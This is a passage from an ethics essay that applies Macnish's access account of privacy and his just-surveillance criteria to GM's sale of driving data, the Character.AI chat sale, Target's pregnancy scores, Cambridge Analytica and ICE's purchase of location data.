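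Insurers say that monitoring rewards good driving with lower premiums, Claims Journal reports. A careful driver who ended up paying less would be closer to row 2, because she gained from a decision that GM made for her. A reckless driver who ended up paying more may only have lost a subsidy from other drivers. Wolff's table gives a reason to distrust GM's decision, but it does not show whether that loss is unfair or that any particular driver deserved cheaper insurance. Macnish would need a further premise to condemn the sale outright, and the obvious one is that GM deceived people. According to the California Attorney General, GM's privacy policy stated that the company did not sell driving or location data.

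In one respect the GM case is better evidence for Macnish than his own café example, where the blackmail works only because the diary's owner believes that the stranger has read it. Most of GM's customers had no such belief. Smalley reports that the company mistakenly told more than 370,000 of them that they were not in Smart Driver and that it was not monitoring them. These drivers had no reason to change how they lived, so they suffered none of the self-censorship that Macnish fears from state surveillance. Insurers could still use their data against them.

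### A robot that goes to court

A closer parallel is Macnish's robot that takes a lawbreaker to court without human involvement. An insurer's pricing software would do much the same if it raised a premium based on a report that no employee had opened.

The driver is in some ways worse off than the lawbreaker. The robot acts on a breach of the law, and a court would presumably hear the lawbreaker before he lost anything. A driver who brakes hard has usually broken no law, and she learns of the insurer's decision only afterwards. Elliott and Soifer point out that people can lose a loan because of a poor credit rating without ever learning what lowered it. The car insurers did at least send notices, which is how many drivers discovered the reports.

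Underwriters may have opened some of the reports. If so, the drivers in those reports also lost some privacy, since GM had given the agencies their names and addresses. But software could have raised their premiums by the same amount without an underwriter, so the financial harm does not depend on anyone reading the reports.

Such software can work from correlations alone. If drivers with many hard stops have more accidents on average, it can raise their premiums without any account of why. Macnish devoted a chapter to this kind of reasoning, "Taking Shortcuts: Correlation, Not Causation, and the Moral Problems it Brings", in *Ethical Issues in Covert, Security and Surveillance Research*, edited by Iphofen and O'Mathúna (2022). Driving reports might raise some of those problems in insurance. Speeding helps to cause accidents, so a driver who pays more for it is paying for a risk she creates.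 Hard braking is less clear, because a driver may brake hard after following too closely or to avoid a child in the road. A nurse on night shifts could pay more for driving late, though her job requires it. And since the identification number belongs to the car, not the driver, a woman could pay more because of her son's mistakes.

Someone who read the file and knew the family could correct errors like these. Automation protects the driver's privacy by removing the human reader, but that reader might have understood her situation.

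### Chats in a bankruptcy sale

Information can also pass to a new controller when the old one fails. Wejo went bankrupt, and on 3 January 2024 the consulting company Jacobs bought its assets and signed an agreement with GM for the same stream of location data.

Character.AI, whose users chat with AI companions, announced bankruptcy in October 2026. These chats can reveal far more about a person than a list of hard stops. The attorneys general of 42 states objected to a sale of the chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026). A buyer nevertheless won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company said users' data would go with the platform, except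 for the accounts and data of people under 18.

On the access account, users lose no privacy in this transfer unless someone on the buyer's side reads their chats. They do, however, get a new controller they did not choose. Before the sale, they seem to be in row 5, because a judge who gains nothing from it has to approve it. But Macnish warns that lobbying can distort decisions in row 5 too, and the creditors have a stronger incentive to argue their case in court than any single user does. The attorneys general partly made up for that imbalance. Once the sale goes through, the buyer decides what to do with the chats, and the users are in row 4.

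### The case for calling it a privacy harm

Nearly everyone who took action against GM called it a privacy matter. The FTC lists three kinds of injury: a loss of privacy about people's daily movements, a greater risk that sensitive information would get out, and financial loss. Macnish can accept the last two. He would dispute the loss of privacy, but only for drivers whose records nobody opened.

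A defender of the control account will say that these drivers lost privacy as soon as GM sold the data. Another objection accepts Macnish's access account but holds that the company itself can have access. If an insurer charges a woman more because she drives at two in the morning, it is natural to say that the insurer knows about her night driving, even if none of its employees does. The company has then accessed her information, so she has lost privacy. Macnish could reply that a company understands only through its staff, or through software that really does understand. The reply is consistent with his definition, but it makes her privacy depend on how the insurer organises its office, which she cannot see and which does not affect her bill.

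Mistaken records support Macnish's view. Suppose the son did the hard braking. The insurer has then learned nothing true about his mother's driving, so it is hard to say that she has lost privacy about it, yet she still pays the higher premium. A control theorist can answer that she lost control over the family's records. That is true, but her premium rose because the insurer used them.

California provides something close to a controlled comparison. GM sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians to the same two agencies. The California Attorney General found that their premiums did not rise, probably because state law forbids insurers to use driving data to set rates. On the control account, these people lost as much privacy as drivers elsewhere. They avoided only the harm from the data's use, so the loss of privacy and that harm can occur separately, as Macnish says.

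But California made GM pay $12.75 million, then the largest penalty under its privacy law, for selling driving data, even though the sales had cost California drivers nothing. The control account easily explains the penalty, whereas Macnish would have to appeal to GM's false assurances and to the risk it imposed on people without asking them. That risk was real, because if a Californian moved to another state, an insurer there might have been free to use her report.

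### Consent, deletion and limits on use

If the main wrong is the loss of control, the law should give control back, through rights to consent and to delete. If it lies in what a new controller can do with the data, the law should restrict that directly. The FTC's order does some of both:

- **Consent.** GM must ask separately for each unrelated service that uses driving or location data, and must keep the request apart from its privacy policy. It may not make the car work worse for people who refuse, unless the feature technically needs the data.
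- **Deletion.** GM had 180 days to delete the data it already held, with exceptions for purposes such as safety research. It must also ask the companies it supplied to delete theirs, and may send them nothing more until they confirm that they have received the request. They do not have to confirm that they have deleted anything.
- **Limits.** GM may collect only what a stated purpose requires. For five years it may not give driving data to consumer reporting agencies even if the driver agrees. After that it may do so with consent, until the order expires after 20 years.

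Trade associations for insurers and data companies asked the FTC to remove the five-year ban. The insurers' group argued that it could harm consumers, limit competition and burden smaller insurers. In its replies to public comments, the FTC (2026) said that drivers who want a discount can still send their data straight to an insurer through an app or a device in the car. In Wolff's terms, this returns the decision to the person who bears the cost. Another commenter complained that companies sell people's data without paying them for it, which is the other half of the problem in row 4, that the benefit goes to somebody else. The FTC replied that GM's customers could now refuse.

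Consent works less well for insurance than this suggests. If careful drivers share their data to get a discount, insurers can treat a refusal as a sign of bad driving and charge people more for keeping control of their data. Deletion often comes too late. When GM discovered its mistake about the 370,000 customers, it allegedly removed them from Smart Driver without telling them and left their data with the brokers and insurers.

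People also cannot ask a broker they have never heard of to delete their data. To address this, California created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which lets a resident send one request to every registered broker. The California Attorney General counted more than 575 of them in May 2026. The state's Delete Act required brokers to begin processing these requests in August 2026. But the act exempts companies to the extent that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act covers them, so a request may not apply to insurance reports like those LexisNexis compiled.

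California's limit on use protected drivers who had never heard of LexisNexis. It did not depend on GM's honesty or require anyone to fill in a form. Fines can also improve the incentives in row 4, because they make the party that decides pay. GM's two settlements with the states come to more than eleven times what it reportedly earned from LexisNexis and Verisk.

Macnish's account therefore favours limits on how data is used wherever the main danger is a decision about price, credit or insurance cover. It also gives a reason to delete data, since nobody can read a file that no longer exists. A rule about insurance premiums would not help a Character.AI user who mostly fears that a stranger will read her chats. Her best protection would be deleting the chats before the buyer takes over.

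## Target and Cambridge Analytica: whether it matters if the watcher is a company or a state

In 2018 Macnish compared companies with intelligence agencies in a review of the philosopher Adam Henschke's *Ethics in an Age of Surveillance* (2017) for the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*. He begins with the telephone records that the NSA and GCHQ collect. He then recalls how the American retailer Target discovered from its data that a teenager was pregnant and accidentally revealed this to her parents. Macnish thinks the two cases raise a "similar question" about how we should treat the surveillance of trivial facts that someone can combine into an intimate one. A woman may not care who knows which moisturiser she buys, but may well care who knows that she is pregnant.

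Macnish compares two ways of finding things out. He does not claim that a shop's knowledge of a pregnancy is as dangerous as a government's.

### The coupons in Minneapolis

The Target story comes from Charles Duhigg's *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012), in the New York Times Magazine. Andrew Pole, a statistician at Target, studied women who had told the company their due dates through its baby-shower registry. He found, for example, that they bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester and stocked up on zinc and magnesium in the first 20 weeks. Using about 25 such products, he could give any shopper a pregnancy score and estimate her due date. He scored every regular female shopper in Target's database and produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

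About a year later, a man walked into a Target store near Minneapolis with coupons for baby clothes and cribs that the company had posted to his daughter, who was still at school. He asked whether Target was trying to encourage her to get pregnant. The manager apologised, and rang a few days later to apologise again. By then the father had talked to his daughter and learned that she was due in August.

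The evidence for the model is fairly good, since Pole described the project at a conference in 2010 as well as to Duhigg. The story about the teenager comes from a single unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Target told Duhigg that almost all his statements were inaccurate, but would not say which.

Even if the conversation took place, nothing in Duhigg's article shows that the model picked out the girl. Eric Siegel, who had invited Pole to the conference, makes this point in a book excerpt reprinted in Piatetsky (2014), *Did Target Really Predict a Teen’s Pregnancy?* The data analyst Kaiser Fung told Harford (2014), in *Big Data*, that such methods have "a huge false positive issue", meaning that many of the women who get the coupons are not pregnant. Harford adds that everyone on the mailing list may have received them. *Target didn’t figure out a teen girl was pregnant before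 her father did* (2020), an article in the AI Incident Database, points out that a single correct guess does not show how often the model was right.

Piatetsky also reports a less convincing argument of Siegel's, that the mailing should not have alarmed a father because Target hid its baby advertisements among others, for lawn mowers or wine glasses. Target began mixing them only after tests showed that some women reacted badly, and Duhigg does not say whether the girl's coupons came before or after the change.

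Macnish therefore states as fact something that Duhigg only implied. But the model alone is enough to raise his question, with or without the teenager.

If the story is true, it is not obvious on Macnish's account that the girl lost any privacy to Target. Software could have scored her and addressed the coupons without anyone at the company learning that she was pregnant, and the store manager had no idea what her father was talking about. Her father was the one who learned her secret. A marketer who read her name on Pole's list would have learned something too, but only that she was probably pregnant.

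### Nine criteria from the ethics of war

Macnish had already proposed a test that applies to any watcher. *Just Surveillance?* (2014) adapts the just war tradition, some 2,000 years of argument about when a state may go to war and how it may fight. He argues that the same questions can help to limit surveillance because it, like war, does harm that is sometimes justified, though he does not think the two are otherwise alike. Seven of his nine criteria concern the decision to watch someone, and the last two concern the methods.

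The table applies Macnish's criteria to a security agency that searches bulk data for terrorists and to a shop that predicts pregnancies. He did not work through these two cases.

| Criterion | The agency | The shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Just cause:** is there a good enough reason? | It wants to save lives | It wants to sell more nappies, which is legitimate but not weighty |
| **Correct intention:** is the stated reason the real one? | Not if it also wants files on dissidents | Not if it talks of better service but plans to sell the scores |
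| **Authority:** is this an appropriate body to do the watching? | Yes, if the state is legitimate and oversees it | Doubtful, since nobody gave a shop this role |
| **Last resort:** have less harmful methods failed? | Perhaps, since questioning a suspect would warn him | No, since it can invite women to join its registry |
| **Declaration:** has the watcher announced the surveillance? | It can tell a judge, and admit in general terms that it watches | It could tell its customers, but Target disguised what it was doing |
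| **Chance of success:** is it likely to work? | Uncertain, because terrorists are rare and false matches common | Probably, since a modest improvement in sales is enough |
| **Proportionality of the decision:** does the reason outweigh the expected harm? | Possibly, with a great deal at stake on both sides | Possibly, with less at stake on both sides |
| **Proportionality of the means:** is the method no more intrusive than the occasion calls for? | Depends on whether it keeps call records or the calls themselves | Harder to defend if it also buys data on divorces and bankruptcies |
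| **Discrimination:** does it avoid watching the wrong people? | No, if it collects everyone's data | No, if it scores every female shopper |

The agency and the shop both do badly on discrimination. *Justifying Surveillance* (2015), which gives a shorter version of the test, criticises the mass collection of phone records for treating everyone as liable to be watched, whatever they have done. Macnish's 2020 definition of mass surveillance includes the same criticism, since it covers people "whether or not" they are liable.

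It is harder to say who is a legitimate target for a shop. For the police, legitimate targets are people whom evidence already connects with a crime. Being pregnant is not a crime, and shoppers have done nothing to make themselves targets. Strictly applied, the criterion would rule out almost all covert study of individual customers. A less strict reading might count a customer as a legitimate target once she asks for offers, but then the justification would be her consent, which Macnish deliberately left out of his test.

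### Authority, consent and proportionality

Whether a reason justifies surveillance can depend on who is watching. Macnish writes that well-founded suspicion of an affair may justify monitoring by a partner, but not by an employer or the state. An employer may monitor someone suspected of shirking, while suspicion of planning a deadly attack is a matter for the state. So neither companies nor states are generally better placed to have just cause. A shop, for example, has at least some business reason to care whether a customer is pregnant, while a police force ordinarily has no reason to.

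The state seems to have a stronger claim to authority than a company, because it has a duty to protect its citizens and can license others, such as private investigators, to act for it. But Macnish denies that only a state can have authority. In his *Response* (2014) to critics of the article, he describes an authority as a body that some suitable body has given a trusted and accountable role, with a scope set by the context. A hospital that monitors its patients could qualify. A shop that infers pregnancies from lotion purchases would struggle to meet any of these conditions except perhaps trust, and its customers would stop trusting it if they found out.

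A company's lack of authority counts against it but does not settle the matter. Macnish calls authority "desirable but not necessary", since otherwise citizens could never justifiably monitor the powerful. He also writes in the same article that the nine criteria together are necessary and sufficient, which cannot be quite right if one of them is not necessary.

Consent seems to favour companies, because people choose where to shop but few choose their government. Macnish limits his test to adults who have not consented, arguing that consent brings problems of its own, such as coercion and exploitation. The theologian Eric Stoddart called this "a disastrous omission". Macnish replied that he had left consent out on purpose, and said that monitoring shoppers without their knowledge still needs a just cause. A company therefore escapes the test only by showing that its customers knew what it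 was doing and agreed, not by pointing out that they are free to leave. The women on Target's registry had volunteered their due dates, but the other shoppers whom Pole scored had not.

Proportionality can make state surveillance easier or harder to justify than a company's. A state can have stronger reasons for watching people, and those people may share in the benefit, whereas most of the profit from a pregnancy score goes to the shop. But a state can also do more damage. A shop that learns of a pregnancy sends coupons, while police in a place that bans abortion might open an investigation.

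Macnish's main corporate example is Hewlett-Packard, which monitored its employees' phone conversations to find the source of a leak. He accepts that a company has a just cause if the leak is purely commercial and doesn't expose malpractice. But monitoring the whole workforce to catch one culprit may well be disproportionate, because the company would overhear innocent people talking to their doctors, banks and spouses. He would say the same of a state that bugged every telephone in a city to catch car thieves.

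Macnish's textbook *The Ethics of Surveillance* also treats companies and states side by side. Its 11 settings include espionage, policing and welfare for the state, and journalism, private investigation and the workplace for private watchers. The computer scientist Kieron O'Hara reviewed the book in *You Are Being Watched* (2018) and found it repetitive, partly because the ethical calculations are much the same in each setting. That is a fault in a textbook, but it supports the idea that one set of questions can be used for both kinds of watcher. Macnish (2022) explained that he did not try to give necessary and sufficient conditions for ethical surveillance in the book, so it is less ambitious than the 2014 article.

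O'Hara's more serious complaint is that the book has little on what companies learn as a by-product of people's internet use, and only two pages on social networks. He adds that online interaction is now often compulsory. If so, the best argument in companies' favour, that people are free to leave them, does not hold online, where companies collect the most data.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy, a private company whose clients hoped to win control of a government. In September 2016 its chief executive, Alexander Nix, told an audience in New York that it had used survey answers from hundreds of thousands of Americans to build a model that predicted the personality of every adult in the United States. A campaign could use these predictions to adapt its message to each voter. Macnish and his co-editor, the defence ethicist Jai Galliott, discuss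 the speech in their introduction to the essay collection *Big Data and Democracy* (2020).

Some of Cambridge Analytica's data came from Facebook. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, offered a personality test as a Facebook app, and about 270,000 people installed it. Facebook then let apps collect data on their users' friends as well, and Kogan passed the results to Cambridge Analytica. In April 2018, Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. More than 99 per cent of them had never installed the test, so they could not have consented through it. Cambridge Analytica announced its closure in May 2018.

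Macnish and Galliott point out that Barack Obama's 2012 campaign had done something similar and was widely admired for it. More than a million supporters downloaded its Facebook app, which also collected data on their friends. The editors repeat an estimate that puts the total at as many as 190 million people, based on an average of 190 friends per download. This counts some people more than once, since supporters of the same candidate often have friends in common, but even half that number would exceed Facebook's figure for Cambridge Analytica. Obama's supporters at least knew which campaign they were helping, whereas Kogan's users thought they were taking a personality test, but the friends had no say in either case.

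Nobody has shown that Cambridge Analytica's profiles decided an election. Senator Ted Cruz, one of its clients, lost the race for the Republican nomination in 2016. The boldest claims for targeted advertising come from those who sell it, such as Nix and Facebook, which advertised the British Conservatives' 2015 victory as a success story for its targeting tools. Britain's Information Commissioner examined Cambridge Analytica's files and reported in October 2020 that the company's own staff had doubted the reliability of its methods. She also found that the company had taken no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries, although a chapter in *Big Data and Democracy* treats its role in that vote as established.

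On Macnish's test, doubts about whether Cambridge Analytica's profiles worked make the surveillance harder to justify, because it intruded on people with little chance of success. If the profiles did work, the campaigns had a stronger reason to use them, but the possible damage to elections was also greater.

The possible damage is less clear than it first appears. Macnish and Galliott see some good in targeting, since a voter who cares about welfare and not defence would rather hear about welfare. They add that politicians have always fitted their message to the listener, from ancient Athens to doorstep canvassing. They think the difference now is that other people may not see the message. A party could put up different posters in different towns, but anyone walking past could read them, whereas a social media advertisement may reach only the people it targets.

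The philosopher Joe Saunders develops this in *Dark Advertising and the Democratic Process* (2020), his chapter in the collection. Dominic Cummings, who directed the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, boasted that the campaign put about 98 per cent of its marketing money into digital advertising and that no journalist reported how it was spending the money. Saunders objects that journalists cannot check such advertisements and opponents cannot answer them. A party can also promise one thing to one group and the opposite to another. He first thought that a democracy is healthier the more its citizens discuss politics, but he came to think that the quality of the discussion matters instead, because people who all receive the same dark advertisement may discuss it eagerly and only confirm one another's prejudices.

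A voter who has never used Facebook also has reason to object if her neighbours elect a government on promises that nobody could examine. No one has collected information about her, so her complaint is not explained by the access account, the control account or Macnish's idea of a security interest. His just war test does better because it can take harm to society into account.

### Customers who cannot leave

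Government surveillance still carries dangers that surveillance by most companies does not. A state can arrest people, and the fear of arrest can keep them from protesting or joining a political party. It can also demand information. Macnish and Galliott note that people who rely on welfare have to tell the state about their lives to be paid. A shopper who dislikes Target's methods, by contrast, can pay in cash and throw away the coupons. In Macnish and Galliott's collection, O'Hara studies how both companies and governments use data to steer people's choices, and argues that legitimacy matters more for governments because they have greater powers to compel.

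Some companies are harder to avoid. In South Africa, the government hired Cash Paymaster Services to distribute welfare payments electronically. The firm used the data it gathered to help its sister companies sell products to the recipients, and took the price out of their welfare accounts. A court case exposed corrupt practices, but the firm kept its contract because the government had no one else to make the payments. The legal scholar Linnet Taylor describes these events in *Public Actors Without Public Values* (2021), and argues that if people can no longer refuse to deal with technology companies, we may need to hold those companies to the standards we set for the public sector.

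Taylor relies on an idea of domination that combines unequal power, dependence and the ability to act arbitrarily. A company can dominate a person in this sense even if it has not yet harmed her, much as the stranger in Macnish's diary example has power over its owner before opening the diary. Taylor's argument is strong for a welfare contractor, or for Apple and Google, whose software runs nearly every smartphone. It is weaker for Target, because its customers can shop elsewhere.

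Public-sector standards would help only if governments kept to them. In 2019, Britain's health department gave Amazon access to National Health Service material so that Alexa could answer medical questions, but withheld parts of the contract to protect Amazon's commercial interests. Macnish's description of authority implies that such an arrangement is worse than either party acting alone, because the state gives the company a public role and the company's commercial secrecy keeps the public from holding either to account.

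### When the state is the customer

Governments can also buy what companies have collected. In September 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had bought access to a tool that draws on location data from hundreds of millions of mobile phones. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get a suspect's past movements from a phone company, but American agencies have argued that the ruling does not cover data that is for sale.

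The access account implies that most of the phones' owners lose no privacy, because no officer will ever look up where they have been. But their data has a new controller, ICE, which can detain and deport people. The purchase also weakens two of Macnish's safeguards. One is declaration, which he values because it makes the watcher answer to someone; his example is the warrant police need to tap a phone. The other is the need for a good reason, since a reason that justified an advertiser in collecting the data does not automatically justify ICE in searching it.

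The philosopher Tom Sorell defends some reuse of this kind in his chapter of *Big Data and Democracy*. Petrol stations install cameras to catch drivers who leave without paying, and he sees nothing wrong with detectives using the pictures to find out where a murder victim was last seen. He thinks the justification weakens as the crime becomes less serious. His argument is persuasive for the murder, where the police already have a crime to solve and want pictures from a particular place and time. It gives much less support to buying records of the movements of hundreds of millions of people before anyone has decided whom to look for.
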